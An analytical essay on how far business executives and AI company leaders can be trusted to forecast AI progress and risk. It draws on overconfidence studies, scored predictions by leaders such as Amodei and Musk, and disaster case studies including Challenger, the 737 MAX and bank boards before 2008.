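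The investment blog Daily Speculations complains that the Wall Street Journal data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the link between extreme hits and large errors arises almost automatically from how Denrell and Fang measured it. The second complaint has some merit, because people who often disagree with the consensus will catch more surprises and also miss by more in ordinary quarters, whatever their ability. This is also why one famous hit is such weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The short period is a more serious weakness, because those years contained no financial crisis, in which some bold forecasts might have proved right. Denrell also goes well beyond the survey when he applies the result to chief executives whom companies hire at great expense from another industry, since the survey covered only economic forecasters.

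### Two thousand founders

The effect of boldness on success is easiest to see with invented numbers. Imagine 1,000 cautious founders and 1,000 bold ones, all equally able.

| | Cautious founders | Bold founders |
|---|---|---|
| Results | All 1,000 earn 1 | 20 earn 40 and 980 earn nothing |
| Total earned | 1,000 | 800 |
| Average | 1 | 0.8 |

The cautious founders do better on average, but the 20 richest founders are all bold. A journalist who interviewed those 20 would hear how they ignored advice to be careful, and might reasonably conclude that boldness was the secret. The journalist would have to find the 980 bold founders who earned nothing to learn that boldness was the worse policy, and they are harder to find because their companies no longer exist. The 20 winners are no better at judging the future than those 980, because they all made the same kind of bet.

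The most successful people may not be the most able, even when everyone takes the same risks. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) modelled repeated selection, in which only people with good enough results remain, and found that the survivors' average skill can rise at first and then fall. A one-round example shows how extreme luck could do this. Suppose 100 people are able and 900 are mediocre. Ability is worth 10 points, ordinary luck adds or subtracts up to 5, and one person in every hundred gets a windfall of 1,000 points.

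About 109 people will score above 5, and 100 of them will be able. Only ten will score above 500, and nine of those will be mediocre. A score above 5 is therefore strong evidence of ability, but a score above 500 is no evidence, because only one in ten of the people who reach it is able, the same share as in the whole group. If business works like this, a board should prefer an executive with a long run of good results to one with a single spectacular result.

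It is hard to measure how much business success depends on luck. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, written by one of the researchers involved, describes a study of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years. The study found fewer than 350 whose results could be distinguished from chance, and a company needed at least ten years in the top tenth to be one of them. The other companies may have had skill too, but their results varied too much for anyone to know. If a company has stayed near the top for well over a decade, that is some evidence of its executive's skill, though only at running that company.

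Even real skill may not make someone's advice better. In the experiments in *Tips From the Top*, 8,693 people played a game after getting advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players was no more useful than anyone else's, but recipients thought it was, apparently because the best players gave more of it. Running a company is very different from playing a game, but executives who comment on AI are also doing something somewhat different from what they are good at.

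### How sure executives are

Making money doesn't require anyone to state a probability, so it takes a separate test to find out whether executives know how uncertain they should be. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey tested this by asking senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, to forecast the stock market's return over the next year. They repeated the survey every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. If they were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time.

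"Managerial Miscalibration" examines more than 13,300 forecasts in which financial executives gave a range they were 80% confident would contain the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell within the range 36.3% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, but a range covering the middle 80% of past returns would have been 42.2 points wide. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that.

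The 2008 crash fell in the middle of the survey, and thousands of executives failed to foresee it. Because they shared this error, the 13,300 forecasts are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. But even in the calmest quarters, the executives' ranges contained the actual return only 59% of the time. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted replied, and they may have been unusually confident.

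The stock market is a fair test of finance executives' calibration, even though hardly anyone can predict it, because good calibration only requires them to give a wide range when they don't know. The executives who gave the narrowest ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Their companies invested and borrowed more, although Ben-David and colleagues could not show that overconfidence was the cause.

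Scientists are also overconfident, as the British experts' forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The scientists and finance executives answered questions too different for a proper comparison, but nothing here suggests that running a company's finances prevents overconfidence.

Feedback helped somewhat. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual executives through 14,800 forecasts and found that they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average. Executives widened their ranges after the market return fell outside them, but the new ranges were still too narrow. They get only one yearly return at a time to learn from, so they could retire before becoming well calibrated.

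Promotion may even favour overconfident people. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by the economists Goel and Thakor that overconfident managers take large risks and so end up either at the top or out of a job, while more careful managers end up in the middle. The theory applies the same reasoning to managers within a company as the example of the 2,000 founders. It remains a theory, but it would explain why competition doesn't remove overconfident people from top jobs.

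### Does having money at stake help?

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) identified overconfident chief executives by looking at decisions about their own money, which they had strong reason to judge well. The study covered 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Most of the chief executives held stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Since their jobs and reputations already depended on the company, financial advisers would tell them to cash in profitable options early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they instead kept such options until the last possible moment.

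Overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company than other chief executives did. If an ordinary chief executive had a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, an overconfident one would have a chance of about 15%. Investors also liked their deals less. The buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million.

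Inside knowledge that the shares would rise doesn't explain well why these executives held on to their options, because they typically made less than they would have by diversifying. A simple taste for risk doesn't fit well either, because they preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash. Malmendier and Tate also got similar results when they identified overconfident executives from how the business press described them. The evidence that these executives bought more companies is stronger than the evidence that the purchases turned out badly, because the latter relies on stock market reactions, which are only investors' guesses about a deal.

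Overconfident executives made the most excess purchases when their company had plenty of cash and the purchase took it into a different line of business. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004), Malmendier and Tate had already found that overconfident executives' investment tracks their companies' available cash more closely than other executives' investment does. Both results matter for AI risk because the leader of a rich company who gives an opinion outside the company's usual business is in much the same position as the executives who made the most excess purchases.

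So the executives who had bet the most on their own judgement seem to have had worse judgement, at least about acquisitions. Money at stake is good evidence that someone means what they say. It keeps out people who are bluffing, but it doesn't keep out people who are sincerely mistaken. Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, review the wider research on executives' biases and conclude that selection, learning and market discipline together are not enough to remove them. (Malmendier helped to build this field, so she is not a neutral judge of it.)

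Malmendier and Tate suggest that overconfidence may lead people to start companies, offset excessive caution and attract employees who share the leader's vision. Society may well benefit from having some founders who are more confident than the evidence warrants, but that doesn't mean anyone should use those founders' probability estimates.

### Years of profit before a disaster

None of these studies asked executives about AI risk. An executive who is overconfident about share prices might still be very good at predicting how quickly hospitals or banks will adopt AI, because sales provide regular feedback on that. We could easily test this by having executives answer the same questions as LEAP's panel and scoring them alongside the superforecasters and economists. Executives might score highest on the questions about adoption.

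Commercial success is weaker evidence of good judgement about rare disasters, because a person can profit for years from a policy whose worst outcome hasn't happened yet. Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by leaving out a safeguard, which creates a 2% chance each year of an accident costing $100 million. The accidents cost $2 million a year on average, twice what the company saves, so the policy is a bad one. But the company has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of getting through 20 years without an accident.

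Two out of three such companies would therefore earn more than their careful competitors for two decades. Their executives would have real profits, long experience and no accidents, but they would be wrong about the safeguard. At that point, most of the industry's most successful leaders would be people who had left the safeguard out.

Having the executives' own money at stake doesn't solve this problem either. If the company is worth $30 million, its owners can't lose more than that, and accidents cost them an average of only $0.6 million a year. They make more on average by leaving out the safeguard, because other people bear the remaining $70 million of damage from an accident. An AI catastrophe could do far more harm than any company could pay for, so a shrewd executive could make the best decision for the owners and still expose everyone else to a risk that isn't worth taking.

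After a disaster, people tend to give too much credit to whoever predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who made the same forecasts but always added a large fixed amount. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. If an AI disaster happens, people who had predicted one every year will look wise for the same reason. To judge them fairly, we would need to count the years in which they were wrong, just as we need to count the bold founders who failed.

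## How reliable are forecasts from people who run AI companies?

AI company leaders know things about AI that outsiders can't yet find out, which could make them better forecasters than other executives. They also have strong commercial reasons to say that AI will advance quickly. Enough of their predictions have now reached their target dates to check how accurate they were.

### What company leaders know

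AI companies test models before releasing them, so their leaders know what the models can do months before the public does. They know whether larger training runs are still producing better models and which research projects have stalled. They also decide how much to spend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's disclosure to investors before selling shares included commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. Until such contracts become public, the people who signed them can estimate the size of future models better than anyone else.

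Most of the inside information that AI company leaders have is useful for forecasting only a year or two ahead. A leader who has seen the model due next spring has an advantage in forecasting next year, but very little advantage in forecasting 2035.

The LEAP panel provides a rough check on how much inside information matters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 20 of its 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If unreleased models clearly supported the leaders' early dates, these employees should give early dates too, yet the industry group's forecasts look much like everyone else's. The check is weak because the other 56 members' forecasts could mask a difference among the 20, and many employees never see the most closely guarded results.

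### What may distort their forecasts

A leader who says that AI will soon do most office work is also telling investors how large the market could be. Engineers and customers prefer the company that seems to be ahead, which gives leaders another reason to predict fast progress. A company also has a reason to play down the danger if it fears new rules, or to play it up if it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more.

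Self-selection can distort forecasts even if every leader is honest and careful. Imagine 100 equally well-informed researchers whose guesses about when human-level AI will arrive are spread evenly between now and 50 years away. Their average guess is 25 years. If only the 20 who expect it within ten years think it's worth starting a company, the founders' average guess is five years. If the whole group is right on average, a journalist who interviews only founders will hear an average forecast that is 20 years too early.

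In contrast, selection probably lowers AI company leaders' estimates of danger. People who come to think the work is unacceptably risky tend to leave, so those who stay and rise to the top may be less worried than their former colleagues.

### Nine predictions that have come due

The table lists predictions with deadlines in 2026 or earlier, from leaders who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The sample is biased because the predictions come from news reports and other people's collections. Reporters cover bold claims more than dull ones. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded had overestimated AI, and warned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes only failures, so it would make any forecaster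 look unreliable.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, 2023 | AI "reasoning capability is two to three years out" | Late 2026 | Right, and probably too cautious |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Robotaxis with no steering wheel | 2024 | Missed by about two years |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will surpass any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Missed |
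| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | "Close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, within 18 months at most | July 2026 | Probably missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
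| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Half of the US population able to use Tesla robotaxis | End of 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Far too cautious |

A success rate calculated from this table would mean little, because no company leader in it publishes a graded record of all their forecasts. By contrast, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades every forecast it makes. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The company leaders also rarely give probabilities, so their Brier scores can't be calculated.

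Successful forecasts are easy to overlook because nobody collects them. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes a November 2023 magazine profile describing a talk in which Huang made his forecast about reasoning. About 20 months after the profile, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. OpenAI expected "more significant discoveries" only from 2028, but Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. OpenAI therefore underestimated what AI would soon do in mathematics, even though it had every reason to promise a lot.

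Hassabis, who was running DeepMind at the time, was talking about a different problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann proof doesn't directly support his claim, since it came from a competitor four months after his deadline. But he was much closer on the general timing than LEAP's experts, whose median forecast for the end of 2027 was only 10%.

### Who writes the code?

Amodei's prediction about code is the most disputed in the table, partly because he didn't say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to cover everyone's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used a reading more favorable to him, counting only Anthropic's code, and concluded that the claim was still false seven months after he made it. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade the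 prediction, and Claude's answer began with a grade of F.

Anthropic disclosed in an amended version of its share-sale filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic therefore passed 90% between October 2025 and September 2026, which took seven to 18 months instead of the three to six that were forecast.

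Other companies and programmers are further behind. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The software company JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* On average, they said AI agents had written about 47% of their code in the previous month, and they had written about 27% without any AI. Only 22% of them let agents write more than 80% of their code.

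AI could still write a much larger share of all code than these averages suggest, because people who rely on agents can produce far more code. Suppose one developer writes 100 lines by hand while another gets 900 from an agent. The average of their AI shares is 50%, but AI wrote 90% of the lines. This may explain why Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded in March 2026 that AI might well be writing at least 90% of new lines. The blogger had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it.

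Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. According to Anthropic's filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, but this doesn't show that the company gets 45 times as much done. If AI wrote exactly 90% of that code, the remaining 10% would be more than 4.5 times an engineer's whole daily output in 2024, which nobody could plausibly type. Either AI's share was well above 90% or the two figures measure different things.

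Amodei was right about the direction of change, at a time when many programmers found the idea ridiculous, but he expected it too soon, even at his own company. He was watching some of the world's most enthusiastic users of AI programming tools, who pay nothing extra for a product their colleagues built. Their behavior was a reasonable guide to how other programmers would come to work, but a poor guide to how soon.

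### Musk's cars

Musk's predictions about self-driving cars are harder to reconcile with trust in inside information, because he has run Tesla for years and can see all of its data. *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026) contrasts his claim that Tesla's robotaxis would serve half of the US population with how little of the country they served almost a year after the deadline. The service began in Austin in June 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Tesla had added only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida. By November, its cars were running without a human supervisor in eight cities. Even if everyone in Texas and Florida could have used them, that would be about 16% of Americans.

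The other prediction, about robotaxis without steering wheels, came true late. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks it as wrong, but Tesla put such a car, the Cybercab, into service in Austin in September 2026.

A statement like Musk's is partly a forecast and partly a target for his staff, and a chief executive can have good reasons to set a target that the company will probably miss. Listeners who need a date should not rely on it. He made two more statements that can be checked at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he expects to sell "a few" Cybercabs before the end of the month and to have a useful humanoid robot in large-scale production around the end of 2027. Tesla's staff still have to move stuck Cybercabs by remote control.

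### Company leaders against the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute compared its LEAP panel's first forecasts with company leaders' statements and found that the median expert expected much less progress. Murphy and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The table shows the comparison as of December 2026.

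| Subject | Company leaders | LEAP's median expert | Which side events favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | Anthropic: AI equal to Nobel laureates in most disciplines by 2027 | 20% chance that AI solves or substantially helps with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | The leaders, in mathematics |
| Self-driving cars | Musk: half of the US population can use Tesla's by the end of 2025 | 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, from all companies | The panel |
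| Jobs | Amodei: AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | White-collar employment grows 2% by 2030 | The panel so far, but years remain |
| General ability | Amodei: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Human-level AI by 2050, if it comes this century | Undecided |
| Medicine | Hassabis: AI may help cure all disease within about a decade | 25% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 come from AI-discovered drugs | Undecided |

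The leaders' forecasts have been most accurate where a computer or a mathematician can check the AI's answer, and least accurate where AI has to work on public roads. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was similarly much better about the software than about hospitals. One would expect this pattern, since leaders can learn what a model can do from a training run but learn nothing from it about insurers or city councils.

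Either forecast in the row on general ability could still prove wrong. Amodei's runs to the end of 2027. The panel's date comes from spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every desk job, on nearly all their tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave that an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance of happening by 2050, which together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The panel expected too little from AI in mathematics and may well be too slow here too, but this question also depends on cost and on occupations where work can't be checked against known answers.

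The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. It sets the middle forecast of a large group against some of the boldest remarks of a few individuals, several of whom said only that something "could" or "may" happen. The panellists also estimated that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer by 2030, as the best description of that year. The institute first reported this figure as the chance experts gave to the scenario, and later corrected its wording.

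The leaders also disagree with one another, so there is no single "AI company" forecast to follow. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that Musk expects human-level AI by the end of 2026, while Hassabis gives it about a 50% chance by 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 50% chance by 2033, so Hassabis is closer to them than to Musk.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Huang suspects that leaders who warn of catastrophe have ulterior motives, and others have suggested what these might be. Alexander (2026) collects the main theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to reject them. One theory is that the warnings are advertising, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running an office. Another is that they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which a government decides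 that AI is too dangerous for all but a few well-connected companies, leaving them the whole market.

Alexander replies that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. He also cites people who were willing to give up money to speak freely, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he is sincere, but not that his forecasts are right.

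He also points out that the leaders held these fears before they had companies to promote. Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he publicly worried about how to get competing AI developers to cooperate on safety. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed.

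This convincingly explains where the beliefs came from, but it explains less about how the leaders use them now, because a sincere fear can also be commercially convenient, and a leader can choose when to mention it. Their choices mostly count against the theory that the warnings are advertising. Obsolete finds that Altman's statements became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, until a 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei's public emphasis also became more optimistic that year. In its filing for investors, where advertising should matter most, Anthropic mentioned the risk to humanity only briefly, and Mowshowitz thinks it played the danger down "quite a lot". Commercial pressure seems to have made these companies more reassuring, at least until their much louder warnings in 2026.

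Regulatory capture is harder to rule out, since it requires only that leaders favour rules their own companies can easily meet. Hong quotes Huang's version of the charge, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." Readers can check this by seeing whom each proposal would bind. The independent safety evaluators that Amodei has proposed would add a duty for Anthropic, though a rich company can bear it more easily than a small one. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept such evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That position is defensible for a company that fears being overtaken, but it makes the call for a slowdown much less demanding for Anthropic than it sounds.

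Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* makes a different objection. Its writer read a recent RAND report on AI risk and found that it overwhelmingly cited a small circle of thinkers, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose judgement he doesn't trust. Researchers who take no company money may still have got their views from the same few people, so a survey of 1,580 researchers may contain far fewer independent opinions. The writer says he doesn't know who the reliable narrators are and wants publicly accountable institutions to make the decisions, but he doesn't conclude that the danger is imaginary.

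### The same test for executives who deny the risk

If a stake in the outcome is a reason to distrust a forecast, executives who say there is nothing to fear deserve at least as much suspicion as those who warn of danger. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. In 2024, Obsolete reviewed public statements by the leaders of the largest technology companies and found that Musk was the only current leader who had explicitly said AI could cause human extinction. Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. If such warnings were good for business, more of these executives should have been giving them.

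Alexander's two questions can also be asked about Huang. The first is whether people without his financial interest agree with him. Some think the danger is exaggerated, and nearly half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave catastrophe less than a 10% chance, but that is a much weaker claim than Huang's, which puts the chance at zero. The second is whether he held the view before it was profitable. In 2023 he said that he had never worried about the technology, but by then AI had already made Nvidia enormously valuable. His view may be sincere, but he lacks the kind of early evidence of sincerity that Amodei and Altman have.

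According to a book by the journalist Cade Metz, which Obsolete cites, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his public warnings about AI, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm with it. Zuckerberg may also have believed Musk was wrong. Two years later he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

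Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight than statements that serve it. In 2023 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a public letter that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, while his chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Scott had more to lose by signing than Nadella had by reassuring people. Scott's signature is good evidence that he believed the letter, but it doesn't make the size of the risk any less uncertain.

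## Does running a company prepare someone to manage a dangerous technology?

The leaders of AI companies also decide how much to spend on testing and when a model is ready for release. They could do this well even if they forecast badly, because a leader can insist on a secure test environment without knowing the exact chance of an accident. AI is too new for anyone to know which kinds of leader handle its dangers best. But spaceflight, aviation, banking and nuclear power have all had rare, severe failures, and researchers and official investigators have studied who made the decisions.

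### Two estimates of the shuttle's risk

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In an appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers gave the low ones. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

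NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

The engineers were too optimistic as well. Years later, NASA analysts used what had been learned from all the shuttle's flights to estimate how dangerous the early ones had been. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the chance of losing the shuttle on its first flight at about 1 in 12. By that estimate, the engineers' figure was about eight times too low and the managers' about 8,000 times too low. The estimate comes from a model and may be somewhat high, since at that level of risk NASA would have had only about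 a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without a loss.

### How the managers got their figure

NASA's Harry Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces the managers' figure to the Moon programme. A 1960s analysis gave Apollo less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator thought such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. Apollo then succeeded, which made it seem that careful design was enough without the statistics.

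The shuttle had less support in Congress than Apollo, so NASA promised that the shuttle would fly often and pay for itself by launching satellites. NASA avoided calculating the overall risk until it had to do so for a flight that would carry a space probe containing plutonium. Analysts found that the greatest danger came from the solid-fuel boosters, a type of rocket that had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA disregarded that record and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, which it called an "engineering judgment". The Air Force saw no quantitative justification for this. An internal study at NASA's Johnson Space Center put the probability of booster failure even lower, at 1 in 100,000.

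NASA officials defended the low figures by saying that the old failures involved uncrewed rockets, and that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have treated the success rate they required as one they had measured.

Successful flights then made the problem look smaller. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, which the designers had never intended. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way through the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Even if the bridge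 stays up, it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

A run of safe landings was also weak evidence. Even with a 1% chance of disaster on every flight, NASA would have had a 79% chance of getting through 24 flights without one. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents made those causes obvious.

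### Were managers the problem?

The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation while the engineers went on objecting, and Challenger took off at 29°F (−2°C). According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the NASA officials who approved the launch didn't know about the engineers' objections. They also didn't know that a project manager had six times in a row waived a formal launch restriction imposed because of the O-rings. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known everything.

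Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines complicate the apparent divide between engineers who understood the risk and managers who did not.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
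| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

The people who knew the engines best put the chance of failure 33 times lower than the engineers at Marshall did. Feynman (1987) also described asking three engineers and a manager at a meeting to write down the chance of an engine failure. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, who had just told Feynman that he had trained as an engineer, eventually said 1 in 100,000. These estimates follow people's jobs and employers more closely than their education. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, whose job combined engineering and management, first opposed the launch but changed his mind after someone told him to put on his "management hat".

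The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that the managers had followed the rules, though she began by assuming they had broken them. Everyone involved had grown used to damaged O-rings one flight at a time, a process she calls the "normalization of deviance". If she is right, more honest managers would not have been enough to save Challenger. The loss of Columbia supports her conclusion. NASA redesigned the boosters and created a new safety office after 1986, but then grew used to insulating foam striking the shuttle during launch, until a piece of foam broke open Columbia's wing.

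### Boeing's 737 MAX

Unlike NASA's managers, who had promises to keep but no business to run, Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model when it developed the 737 MAX. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, approved the aircraft in March 2017. Within about two years, two of them had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

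JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists pressure to produce the aircraft quickly, faulty design assumptions and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors that congressional investigators identified. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the pressure included countdown clocks that senior managers had installed in conference rooms, and that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, the airlines and the pilots.

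The investigators were also concerned about who had authority over safety decisions. The FAA delegated some certification work to Boeing employees, who checked an aircraft for the regulator while their employer was trying to sell it. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts. A company or regulator may benefit little from excellent engineers if other people can overrule them.

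The committee blamed engineers as well as commercial managers. Its summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), begins its list of causes with "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers". Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 under Jim McNerney, who had come from General Electric and 3M. But its chief executive during the approval and both crashes, Dennis Muilenburg, had the background that people often wish company leaders had. He was an aerospace engineer who had spent his whole career at Boeing.

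The report is limited evidence because the committee's Democratic staff wrote it with hindsight and it covers only one aircraft. Boeing and Airbus have built many very safe airliners while competing just as hard, so commercial pressure can't be enough to cause disaster. Airliners were also far safer than the space shuttle, which wasn't a commercial product.

### Financial experts on bank boards

Accident reports mostly cover organisations that failed, so they can't show how often the same kind of leader succeeds. Studies of banks before the 2008 financial crisis come closer to showing this, because researchers can compare many banks and see which ones lost the most. A bank's board includes independent directors, who don't work for the bank and are supposed to supervise the people who do. It seems obvious that these directors should understand finance.

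Minton, Taillard and Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. An earlier version of the study, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), found that the link between expertise and losses was stronger at larger banks.

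Minton and colleagues think the experts may have understood the risks well and judged that taking them was good for shareholders, who gain fully from a successful gamble but can't lose more than they invested. A director who knew less about complex securities might have been too nervous to approve them. Minton and colleagues also checked whether powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

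Germany's cooperative banks are a useful comparison because they belong to their members and have no outside investors watching a share price. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, studied 200 of them between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards again took more risk, but this time they did not perform better. Froneberg and colleagues suspect that the entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident. That would fit the evidence on overconfident chief executives better than it would fit the idea that boards take risks after carefully calculating what benefits shareholders.

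Neither study can prove that the experts caused the risk-taking, because a bank that planned to expand into complicated investments would have had good reason to recruit directors who understood them. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that putting subject experts in charge automatically makes an organisation safer.

Procedures may matter more than who is on the board. *Risk governance* examines American banks after regulators pressed boards to decide explicitly how much risk they would accept. The banks that adopted this practice performed better and were less exposed to extreme losses. Well-run banks may have been quicker to adopt it, so the practice may not explain all of the difference.

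### Leaders who know the core work

The best-known evidence in favour of expert leaders comes from Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership. In a 2011 study of highly ranked American hospitals, she found that those run by doctors scored about 25% higher on quality than those run by professional managers. She had earlier found that universities' research tended to improve after they appointed an accomplished scholar as president. She and two economists also analysed more than 15,000 professional basketball games and found that coaches who had been outstanding players won more.

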